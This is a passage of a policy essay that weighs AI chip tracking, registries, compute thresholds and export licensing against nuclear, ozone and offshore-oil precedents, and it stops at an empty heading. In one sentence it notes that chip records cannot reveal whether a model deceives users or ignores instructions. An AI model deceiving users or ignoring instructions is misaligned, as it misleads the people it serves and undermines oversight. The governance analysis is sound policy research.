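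After Iraq, the IAEA's inspectors went beyond bookkeeping and learned to investigate by analysing dust, satellite images and trade records. Building this capacity took a scandal, new legal powers and several years. It also stayed within the nuclear field. When governments banned chemical weapons, they set up a separate inspectorate in The Hague instead of extending the IAEA's job. The new body opened in 1997 and hired its own chemists.

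### How well does the comparison with compute hold?

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the supply chains for uranium and AI chips. Miners produce uranium ore, and enrichment plants turn it into fuel or bomb material. Factories produce chips, and developers use them to train models above or below some level of capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor, so authorities might track chips by serial number from the factory to the data centre, as they track uranium.

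In an appendix footnote, however, Sastry and colleagues say that a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant, because training uses chips to process data. The IAEA's balance equation works because uranium that enters a plant must either leave or stay there. This doesn't hold for data and model weights, because people can copy them. A chip registry would be closer to a list of the world's centrifuges, which the IAEA has never had. It came closest in Iran, where the 2015 nuclear deal let it monitor centrifuge production until Iran began to withdraw access in 2021.

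Chips are easier to count than uranium because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. An inspector doesn't need to allow for measurement error, as they would when weighing uranium powder. If the register lists 10,000 chips and the building contains 9,900, 100 are missing.

Detecting what people have used AI chips for is much harder. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips emit no radiation, so customs officers can't scan for them as they can for nuclear material. Uranium enrichment also leaves physical traces, whereas a chip used for three months on a forbidden training run is the same as one used to recommend videos. Inspectors who arrived afterwards would have to rely on the owner's logs.

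The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which the appendix also acknowledges, is that leaked information is more useful to whoever obtains it in the case of AI. Countries that obtained bomb designs have often failed to build a bomb because they lacked the material and the practical skill. Somebody who obtains a model's weights can skip the training that required so many chips. A nuclear regulator can therefore concentrate on the material, but controls on chips stop protecting against a particular model once its weights are public.

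Sastry and colleagues give nuclear controls some credit for the small number of nuclear states and the absence of nuclear terrorism, while noting that North Korea acquired weapons anyway. That seems fair, but alliances, cost and technical difficulty also discouraged countries from building weapons, so we can't tell from the record how much the accounting contributed. They also concede that the system grew out of crises over several decades, which fits what happened after Iraq. The system is good evidence that rival governments can agree to have their nuclear material counted, but weaker evidence that counting is enough.

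### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators and cars, make foam and clean circuit boards. CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. A handful of chemical companies made them in the United States, so the government could begin with a short list of producers. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, developed countries agreed to limit CFCs. They later tightened the limits to require production to stop by 1996, with small exceptions.

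The United States met these limits with allowances. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave companies already in the business the right to make or import a set quantity, and reduced that quantity over time. Companies had to report what they produced, imported and exported every quarter. Congress added an excise in a budget law of 1989, and it took effect in January 1990. The tax on a shipment was

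base rate × ozone-depletion factor × weight in pounds

where the factor measures how much damage a chemical does relative to a standard CFC. With the 1995 base rate of $5.35, a pound of CFC-12, the usual coolant for cars, owed $5.35. A pound of methyl chloroform, a solvent with a factor of 0.1, owed about 54 cents, and a pound of halon-1301, a fire suppressant with a factor of 10, owed $53.50.

The base rate began at $1.37, and the tax raised $360 million in 1990, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. The later figures in the table come from Internal Revenue Service (IRS) economist Sara Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993* and *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*.

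| Year | Base rate per pound | Revenue ($ million) | Chemicals taxed on sale or use (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $1.67 | 580 | not given |
| 1993 | $3.35 | 757 | 375 |
| 1994 | $4.35 | 612 | not given |
| 1995 | $5.35 | 515 | 135 |

Between 1993 and 1995, the rate of the tax on ozone-depleting chemicals rose by 60% and the taxed quantity fell by 64%, so revenue fell. An agency funded by this tax would have lost a third of its income in two years because the policy was working. No agency depended on it, because the money went into the government's general fund, which Congress could spend on anything. The tax did not pay for the EPA's experts or customs inspections.

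It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the tax. As Boroshok explains, a limit on production raises the price by itself, and a tax then captures money that would otherwise go to the producers. If buyers will pay $8 for a pound that costs $1 to make, a tax of $5 takes most of the producer's windfall without changing the price. The tax reduces output further only if it pushes the price above the level the limit alone would have set. That may well have happened, because output fell faster than the treaty required. Hoerner, in *Tax Tools for Protecting the Atmosphere*, credits the tax with stimulating the extra reductions, but Boroshok attributes them to the Clean Air Act of 1990 and the industry's work on substitutes.

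The IRS did learn to tax goods that are hard to inspect. Foreign factories cleaned electronics with CFC-113, so importers owed tax on computers for a chemical the computers no longer contained. The IRS published tables with a standard weight of chemical for each product, and importers paid less tax if they could prove that the manufacturer had used less. It also taxed the stocks dealers held each January when the rate went up, so that nobody could avoid an increase by buying early. Both techniques would be useful to an office taxing chips, because chips often cross borders inside servers and companies could stockpile them before a tax began.

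### The refrigerant smugglers

Developing countries had ten more years to stop making CFCs, and millions of American cars still needed them. After the 1996 ban, a pound of CFC-12 that cost $1.50 in Mexico could sell for up to $18 in the United States, according to the EPA. Pasfield and Paeffgen (2013) report that ozone-depleting chemicals were second only to cocaine among the goods smuggled through Miami in the mid-1990s. Their law-review article, *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax*, treats the tax on these chemicals as a warning for climate policy.

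According to the two lawyers, the government had most of the information it needed, but in separate offices. The EPA knew which companies held allowances and checked their reports carefully, but it was largely unaware that companies without allowances were also importing CFCs. The Customs Service knew who was importing CFCs but not that they were being phased out. The agencies put this information together partly by luck. A border inspector near Miami learned of the restrictions when she had her car's air conditioning replaced. Alarmed by the amount of CFCs coming in, she called the EPA, which told her that many of the importers were breaking the law.

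Once officials were looking for smuggled chemicals, smugglers began to falsify paperwork. Recycled chemicals were exempt from the import limits, so they labelled new ones as recycled. In 1997 almost all the halon-1301 that the United States imported from China was labelled as recycled, although China's only recycling plant couldn't have produced that much. Other smugglers claimed that their goods were only passing through the United States. One indictment that the EPA publicised accused a company and several people of importing over 4,000 tons of CFC-12, selling it domestically and claiming to have re-exported it, which allegedly avoided more than $22 million in tax.

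In response, customs officers, EPA and IRS agents and government lawyers formed a task force in Miami, which the Justice Department called "Operation Cool Breeze". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice* reported that authorities had seized 1.5 million pounds of illegal imports in the roughly three years to January 1997. Officials estimated that smugglers had brought in at least 20 million pounds in 1996, equal to about 15% of the legal, taxed quantity in 1995. ACHR News' *R-12 smuggled into U.S. in refrigeration systems* later reported 88 convictions under the national effort that began in 1995. Pasfield and Paeffgen judge that enforcement eventually curbed the black market.

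The phase-out succeeded anyway, and the capacity it built lasted. The EPA later applied allowances to HCFC-22, a milder ozone-depleting refrigerant, and federal and state agents investigated its smugglers together. After a new law in 2020, the EPA also required allowances, from January 2022, for bulk imports of hydrofluorocarbons, which don't harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. This time a joint task force was finding illegal shipments early on, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Crackdown on Imports of Illegal HFCs*.

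This is the clearest example of transfer in the three cases, but the new task was much like the old one. The new gases come in similar cylinders, from many of the same companies, and officials count them in kilograms. Nobody at the EPA had to work out what customers were doing with the gas. The equivalent for chips would be an agency that began with Nvidia's processors and later added a new kind of AI hardware.

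### Offshore oil

An oil platform is hard to hide, and most offshore oil in the United States lies under federal seabed. Companies must lease an area before drilling there, and they pay the government a royalty, a share of the value of what they produce. The government therefore knew who was operating and how much oil they produced, and it could stop their work. From 1982 one agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed, collected the money and enforced the safety rules. By 2008 it was collecting over $20 billion a year.

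On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP was leasing, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed eleven workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. President Obama's commission blamed BP and its contractors, but it also faulted the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's finding that "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". Its co-chairman Bob Graham said that this conflict of interest had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

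The commission also found that the regulator didn't know enough. Graham called its officials "consistently outmatched" and said the Interior Department, to which MMS belonged, lacked the expertise to enforce its rules, according to KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011). The agency's funding stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. A speaker at a U.S. House hearing in July 2010 said MMS struggled to recruit qualified engineers and inspectors, and had let oil companies decide for themselves how to comply with one requirement.

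MMS collected large sums from the industry while its safety staff fell behind. This happened because the royalties went to the Treasury, the states and various funds, and Congress set the agency's budget separately. A chip tax would work the same way unless the law creating it directed the revenue to the regulator.

In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan gives reasons to doubt that the combination of jobs at MMS was the whole cause. He counted the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified. Between 1982 and 1995, 22 of 77 dealt with offshore regulation, but between 1996 and 2009 only one of 41 did, and it was mainly about drilling on land. Over the same years, Congress waived royalties to encourage deepwater drilling, and polls found the public moving from environmental protection towards growth. The agency had the same three jobs throughout, so its structure can't explain why attention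 to safety faded when it did, and a separate safety agency would have faced the same Congress.

MMS also wasn't especially good at collecting money. Before the spill, most proposals to reorganise it were meant to fix its failures as a tax collector, and they would have combined more functions in one agency. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported on a programme of about 50 employees that collected royalties in oil instead of cash. Nine of the 19 employees he accused had accepted gifts from the industry, including trips and parties, and two had had sexual relationships with industry employees. This looks more like capture than like a tax office neglecting everything else to raise revenue.

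The commission's account and Carrigan's can both be true. Combining the jobs gave managers a reason to favour drilling, and the politics of the period removed checks that might have restrained them.

### Splitting the agency, and Norway's example

The Interior Department began to break up MMS within a month of the explosion. It moved revenue collection into a new office in October 2010, and a year later it divided the rest into one bureau for leasing and another for safety. The commission's co-chairs had complained that, under the first version of the plan, every division still reported to the same senior official. Carrigan found that the final split also did little to change how the staff worked together. The number of hearings on regulation fell from thirteen in 2010 to three in 2012. Carrigan's evidence covers only the first years after the spill, so it can't rule out that the safety bureau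 improved later.

Norway separated these functions almost from the beginning. In 1972 it created a state oil company, Statoil, to do business and a Petroleum Directorate to provide technical expertise and supervision, while a ministry set policy and the tax authorities collected the tax. The directorate's safety staff answered to the ministry responsible for labour rather than the one seeking more oil production, and they became a separate agency in 2004. That agency has since taken on offshore wind and the storage of carbon dioxide under the seabed, which require many of the same engineering skills.

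Other oil producers have tried to copy this arrangement. To see whether they should, Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller compared ten countries, including Norway, Brazil, Nigeria, Angola and Saudi Arabia, in *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (2011). They found that separating business, policy and regulation had worked in countries that already had both capable institutions and political competition. Some countries without these did reasonably well by leaving all three functions with one competent organisation, at least while the same leaders stayed in power. Where skilled officials are scarce, dividing them among three bodies can leave none able to do its job. Countries with political competition but weak institutions were the hardest cases, because no one body could hold control and they couldn't staff several.

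Applying this study to safety or to chips requires care. It measures how well countries developed their oil, not how often rigs exploded, and it focuses mainly on state oil companies, which the United States has never had. With ten countries, it is also hard to tell whether separation helped or whether capable governments tend to choose it.

Even so, it suggests different advice for different governments. The United States or a European country could reasonably leave a chip tax to its tax office, which already works, and put AI safety in a separate agency. Staffing that agency would be harder, because it would need specialists that most governments have hardly begun to hire. A small country with perhaps a dozen officials who understand AI might do better to keep them in one agency for some years, with rules against the obvious conflicts of interest.

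### What worked, and whether chips are similar

The ozone programme achieved its purpose, and nuclear safeguards have done so in most countries. Both measured quantities closely tied to harm. A pound of CFC-12 does about the same damage whoever releases it, and the IAEA can specify how many kilograms of enriched uranium are cause for concern. The number of chips is only partly tied to harm, because the same 20,000 chips could be training a dangerous model or serving advertisements.

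Both the IAEA and the EPA also improved greatly once they could check declarations against evidence that the declarer didn't control. The IAEA used dust, satellite images and other countries' export records, and the EPA used customs data. Chips look promising here because packaging companies, server makers, customs offices and electricity suppliers each hold a separate record of roughly the same hardware. The experience in Miami suggests that somebody needs explicit responsibility for comparing these records from the first day, and the legal right to see them all.

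The regulated parties also had reasons to cooperate. American chemical companies came to support international limits partly because they feared that domestic rules alone would put them at a disadvantage, according to Resources for the Future's *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. They could also sell the substitutes. Most countries accept nuclear inspectors because they want their neighbours inspected too. AI companies might also prefer common rules to national ones, but they have no substitute for computing power to sell, so they would probably tolerate a registry much more easily than a limit.

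The incentive to smuggle depends on the profit per item, and a light tax on chips would add little to it. A 1% tax on a $30,000 chip is $300, which is hardly worth a false customs declaration, whereas the ozone tax alone was several times the Mexican price of the gas. A ban on selling chips to a particular country can create a much stronger incentive, because a chip fits in a suitcase and the ban can raise its price there by thousands of dollars.

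In every case where an agency applied its skills to a new task, the task was closely related to its existing work and its legal mandate had changed first. The EPA moved from one refrigerant to the next, and Norway's safety engineers moved from oil platforms to offshore wind farms. For a chip agency, the closely related tasks would be inspecting data centres and checking what cloud companies report about their customers. Testing what a model can do is much less closely related, and would require both a new law and a different kind of specialist.

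## What could a government learn by tracking AI chips?

A chip registry would work much like a register of cars. It would record each chip's number, owner and address, and the owner would have to report any change. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, describes the basic design.

### From the factory to the scrapheap

Each factory would register chips as it made them by sending the agency their identification numbers. Chipmakers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove, and according to Asterisk fewer than two dozen factories can make such chips. Someone could copy a printed number, so a secret key inside the chip is a better identifier. Nvidia fuses such a key into each H100, and the chip can use it to sign a message that no other chip could sign.

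The buyer and seller of each chip would both report the sale, and the agency would check that the reports match. Chips usually reach data centres inside servers, so server makers would have to report which chips they put in each machine. Google would have to register the chips it makes for its own use when it switched them on. Owners would declare each chip's address and report every move or resale, and inspectors would visit to check the declarations against the machines.

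The last report comes when a chip breaks or its owner retires it. Somebody should confirm that the chip no longer works, because owners could otherwise hide working chips by declaring them scrapped, much as smugglers hid new refrigerants by labelling them recycled.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and rates a chip registry "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Who keeps the registry matters more than the technology. Asterisk suggests a government agency, an international body, an industry association or an independent watchdog. If an industry association kept it, the government would learn only what it had a legal right to ask for.

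In early December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a law that could create part of a registry. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking or counting advanced chips sent abroad. But Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March allowed the department to record where each exported chip is and who uses it, but did not require it to. The department could therefore enforce the act without building a registry, and any registry it did build would not include chips that stayed in the United States.

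### What an inspection can establish

Suppose a register lists a million chips, and 1% of them are missing from their declared addresses. An inspector who picks one chip at random has a 99% chance of finding it in place. The chance of finding 300 random chips all in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of discovering at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The size of the register hardly affects this result. What matters is how small a loss the inspectors want to be able to catch.

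| Share of chips missing | Missing chips, out of a million | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 |

One missing chip gives inspectors a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that anybody has broken the law. The owner may have sent it for repair or mistyped its number.

The calculation assumes that inspectors draw chips from the whole register, which could mean travelling to hundreds of buildings. They would probably visit a few sites and check many chips at each, which can make them much less likely to detect missing chips. Suppose the million chips are registered in equal numbers at 100 data centres, but one of the buildings is empty, so 1% of the chips are missing, as before. Inspectors who check 30 chips at each of ten randomly chosen sites still make 300 checks,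 but they have only a 10% chance of choosing the empty building.

Inspections also need to be a surprise, because an owner who knew the date could borrow chips from another site. The March version of the Chip Security Act would accept "periodic" on-site audits as one of several ways to comply. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that this wording doesn't require random or short-notice visits. The objection looks statistically right to me, since the 95% figure holds only if owners can't predict which chips the inspectors will check.

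Even a perfect inspection covers only the chips on the register. Iraq's declared uranium was all in place while it ran a secret nuclear weapons program. If a factory never reported a chip, or a Chinese foundry made it for Huawei outside the scheme, it can't appear in the inspectors' sample. To estimate how many such chips exist, the agency would have to compare the register with packaging output, customs data and electricity use. Ansari considers trade data and rough power monitoring usable now, but knows of no published study that measures how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Small projects would be hard to spot from their power use. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or roughly what fifteen H100 servers draw.

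### Checking location from a distance

Remote checks could solve the problem of the empty building, because an agency could sample chips everywhere without travelling. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

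maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. It could therefore be in Malaysia but not in mainland China. An operator can't speed up an answer, so a fast one shows that the chip is nearby. A slow answer shows very little, because the operator may have delayed it. The method fails if somebody extracts the key that identifies the chip and puts it in another machine close to the server.

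Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. According to the April 2026 review, the software version is a near-term option, but versions with strong protection against tampering still need research.

Nvidia has since put a version into use. In May it released Fleet Intelligence, a service that collects data from a program on the customer's servers, including which chips are there, how busy they are and how much power they use (Nvidia, 2026). The service can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine, but Nvidia states that this works only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not for the older generation that includes the H100. On 30 November the company announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the tool to provide location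 data for US government audits. The tool covered over 100,000 chips at the time, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That is probably a few per cent of Nvidia's AI chips at most.

This makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. The tool's release is better evidence, but it shows only that tracking works for customers who cooperate.

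Nvidia may learn more from chip tracking than the government does. Nvidia runs the tracking service, and US officials see the data during audits. Nvidia doesn't automatically receive every customer's location data either, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The company is creating senior posts for compliance, security and "global intelligence". If the Commerce Department only asks Nvidia for answers, Nvidia's staff will gain most of the expertise.

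### From counting chips to checking their work

A regulator interested in the most capable models needs to know which chips work together and what they are computing. The methods for finding this out are at very different stages of development.

| Method | What a government would learn | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | Who says they are training a large model | Usable now |
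| Physical inspection | Whether sampled chips are in place | Usable now |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now if the cloud company cooperates; near-term if users try to evade it |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Near-term |
| Location software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Secure enclaves | Whether particular software ran | Needs research and development |
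| Training snapshots | Whether the declared training produced the model | Needs research and development |
| Counters on the chip | How many operations it performed | Needs research and development |

Reports are the easiest to introduce. Ansari takes the revoked US order of 2023 as proof that governments can administer such reporting. The order seems to be weak evidence, because it lasted less than 15 months and nobody had tested whether the reports were accurate and complete. Asterisk proposes also requiring developers to register large training runs in advance, describing the planned model, their safety measures, the previous version's test results and the tests planned for the new one.

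A cloud company could check such declarations without seeing a developer's code by looking at a job's power use, network traffic and processor activity. Software trained on these signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But if training runs are rare, most of the jobs it flags will be something else. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs. It will flag nine or ten training runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five in six flags will be false. No one has systematically tested how well the software works against users who disguise their jobs.

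Secure enclaves could give a regulator stronger evidence. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect, and it can sign a statement about the software it ran. A developer could use one to show, without handing over the model, that it had run a required safety test. Ansari reports that the technology doesn't yet work across several AI chips, but Intel now lists multi-chip checks for Nvidia's H100 and B200. Tracking one training run across many thousands of chips is still much harder. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into the enclaves on Intel's ordinary processors.

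The researcher Yonadav Shavit developed another method, which resembles an audit of a company's books. During training, the chips save occasional snapshots of the model's weights. The developer gives the inspector a hash of each snapshot, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspector later picks a stretch of training, repeats it on a computer that both sides trust, and checks that it leads from one snapshot to the next. The inspector doesn't need to repeat the whole run, but nobody has yet shown that the method is both secure and efficient.

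Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying the counts. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, regulators could start relying on it sometime between about 2032 and the end of 2034.

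### What a threshold adds

A compute threshold turns a quantity of hardware into a legal duty. A developer can estimate the operations used in training as

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If 10,000 of them run at 40% of that rate, they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach a total of 10²⁵ in about 29 days. Those 10,000 chips are 1% of a register of a million chips, so 300 random checks would probably reveal that some were missing. But 1,000 hidden chips could do the same training in about 290 days, and 300 checks would have about a 26% chance of finding any of them missing.

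The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model and bring in outside experts. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

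The threshold doesn't give a regulator any staff. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned to employ more than 140 people, but only one of the office's five units was for AI safety. The others worked on areas such as research, innovation and legal compliance. The EU's budget covers the staff's salaries, and the AI Act doesn't require developers to pay a fee.

The Commission's power to enforce these duties with fines began only in August 2026, so four months of notifications and information requests can't show whether the AI Office has become a capable regulator. The number of notifications wouldn't show it either, because a developer can send one in an afternoon, while the office's staff may need months to judge a set of safety tests. Better evidence would be a case in which the staff found a fault that the developer had missed or hidden, and got it fixed.

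The AI Office also has no chip register to check developers' reports against. Ansari observes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on self-reported figures from companies. A register combined with cloud records would help. If a developer declared 8 × 10²⁴ operations but had rented 10,000 H100s for 60 days, it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵, and the office would have good reason to ask how the chips had been used.

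Some models could stay under the threshold and still be dangerous. A developer could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one below the threshold. It could also improve an existing model with a little extra training, or let a model spend more computing power on each answer. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because the computing power behind the largest models has doubled about every six months. One proposal that Ansari cites would raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. Regulators would then have fewer models to examine but would miss more of the risky ones.

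### Knowing the hardware and knowing the model

With good chip records, a regulator would know who could train a large model, roughly how large it could be and when it might be ready. It wouldn't know whether the model helps people make weapons, deceives its users or ignores instructions. Two models trained on the same chips for the same number of days can differ in all these ways. Extra training can change a model's behaviour using less than 1% of the original computing power, which is too little for chip records to reveal.

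A government can learn about models without tracking chips. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests them before release by agreement with their developers, but developers can stop cooperating. Chip records could help the institute notice a large model that nobody had offered for testing, though they wouldn't make its testers more skilled.

Chip tracking therefore mainly helps a regulator of AI models work out whom to question and when. The regulator's staff would also practise spotting contradictions between two companies' accounts, but not judging a model's behaviour. Asterisk's registration form would collect safety test results, but only because its designers added questions about them. The regulator would still need people who could tell a good test from a bad one.

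### Surveillance, trade secrets and state power

A government learns more from more detailed checks, but these also raise stronger objections. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would do the checking, why anyone should trust them and how they would keep the information safe. They cite the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple help open a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court had settled whether the government could compel a company in this way. Bernabei and colleagues expect chip companies to resist as well, even if the data is harmless.

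One proposed safeguard is for chips to report only a few things, such as whether training has passed a threshold or snapshots of the model's weights, and never the training data. Reporting that a threshold has been passed reveals little, but weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a government office holding copies from every leading company would be an obvious target for thieves. Hashes of the weights are much safer because nobody can rebuild a model from them, though an inspector who wants to repeat part of the training still needs access to the weights somewhere.

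Location data is less sensitive, especially if it only identifies the country a chip is in, as in the system that Foster first proposed. Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring program so that customers can inspect it. A draft of the Chip Security Act also excluded consumer devices and banned any feature that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. But Chinese regulators asked Nvidia whether location checks could be used for monitoring, Evertiq (2025) reported, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden means of access.

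The concern about state power is mostly about what a government could do with the records. A corrupt or oppressive government could use a register to find and punish companies it disliked. If officials could also switch chips off remotely, the few countries that control chip production would have power over everyone else's data centres. One proposed safeguard is to require several governments to agree before anyone uses the switch, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such a system in detail. Even Barnett and Scher, who strongly support chip controls and want governments to be able to halt AI development worldwide, rate the risk of a harmful, lasting concentration of power as medium under their preferred plan in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

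In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends chip regulation against critics of Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Under the plan, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts about their work and prove which code they were running. Eventually, either government could halt the chips.

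Alexander compares these rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register, keep their stock secure and submit to inspections, yet a month's supply costs $14 and the country hasn't become a police state. He argues that chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent and make the chip industry more heavily regulated than about 95% of industries. He adds that the US government already requires chipmakers to check their customers' identities and security before selling certain chips to China, and that hardly anyone complained.

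Alexander concedes some larger drawbacks. After 2030, Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It might also tax phones and laptops if production grew so much that someone could assemble enough of them to train a frontier model. He responds to the fear of concentrated power by arguing that the current race could give even more power to a single company or government. But he admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it.

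His argument works well for a registry. If Amazon has to report its chips to an inspector, the government learns nothing about what an ordinary person does with a laptop. But the comparison with medicines is less reassuring than he suggests, because pharmacies also enter each patient's prescription in a database that doctors across the state can read. That system began with factories and now holds records about individuals. The equivalent for chips would be a record of what each cloud customer computes. Governments also can't switch off medicines after they are sold, so the part of Plan A that would let them disable chips needs a separate defence. A legislature that only wanted to know who owned the chips could create a registry without the power to record customers' computing or disable chips, and require a new law before any agency could add either power.

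## Has licensing chip exports made the licensing agency more capable?

If the ambitious claim about chips is right, an office that controls them should gain money, staff and skill, and then use these to oversee AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has had four years to do so, since it began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Its published figures make it possible to compare its performance before and after that date.

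BIS is an imperfect test because its figures reflect more than chip licensing. Almost half of the applications it processed in the year after the first chip rules were for firearms or for military goods such as aircraft parts, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine earlier in 2022 also brought BIS extra work and extra money.

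### How BIS decides a licence

An exporter tells BIS what it wants to sell, to whom and for what purpose. A licensing officer works out which rules apply, checks the buyer against lists of suspect companies, and normally refers the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State within nine days. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approving it, denying it or sending it back. If they disagree, a committee of officials from those three departments and Commerce, which oversees BIS, reviews the case. A department that objects to the outcome can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. The process should take at most 90 days, but the time an exporter spends answering questions doesn't count toward that limit, as CSIS explains in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.

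Few license applications become disputes. BIS processed nearly 38,000 in fiscal year 2023, of which the committee reviewed 614 and passed 45 to more senior officials. BIS approved 85% of all applications, denied less than 2%, and returned the rest without a decision.

A sound decision depends on knowing who the buyer is. BIS analysts research some foreign buyers, and in that year they supplied information on 629 applications. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that this information often failed to reach the people who needed it. BIS kept its background reports on a classified website that few reviewers in other departments could open. Energy Department officials didn't always know a report existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended denying a licence just to force a meeting at which BIS would have to share what it knew.

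The Defense Department also told the auditors it believed BIS had removed agreed safety conditions from seven licences without asking. BIS replied that two of the licences did carry conditions, and that the conditions it had removed from the other five were repetitive or irrelevant.

An earlier review by the Commerce Department's inspector general was more favourable, judging the licensing officers' work adequate, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. The inspectors examined 76 of the 17,801 licences for China that BIS had approved in the five years to September 2022. That sample is so small that even if they had chosen the licences at random and found no fault in any of them, about 4% of the total, or roughly 700 licences, could still have been flawed.

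### Checking what happens to the goods

In an end-use check, an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether it is a real business, has the goods and is using them as the licence allows. BIS can do this before it grants a licence, but usually does so after the goods have shipped. In 2023 about a quarter of checks led to further action, such as a refused licence or an investigation.

These visits need the host government's permission, and before October 2022 China had not allowed one for over two years. BIS then adopted a policy that lets it put a company on its Unverified List, which makes buying US goods harder, if the government keeps blocking a check. If the company remains unchecked after 60 days, BIS can move it to the Entity List, which cuts it off from many US goods unless the seller has a licence. Over the following year BIS completed more than 130 checks in China, an official said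 in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

This is the clearest gain in BIS's capacity since the chip controls began, and it came mainly from a legal threat that the Chinese government took seriously. BIS still needed officers to make the visits, and the threat will stop working if BIS is no longer willing to use the Entity List.

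### BIS before and after the chip rules

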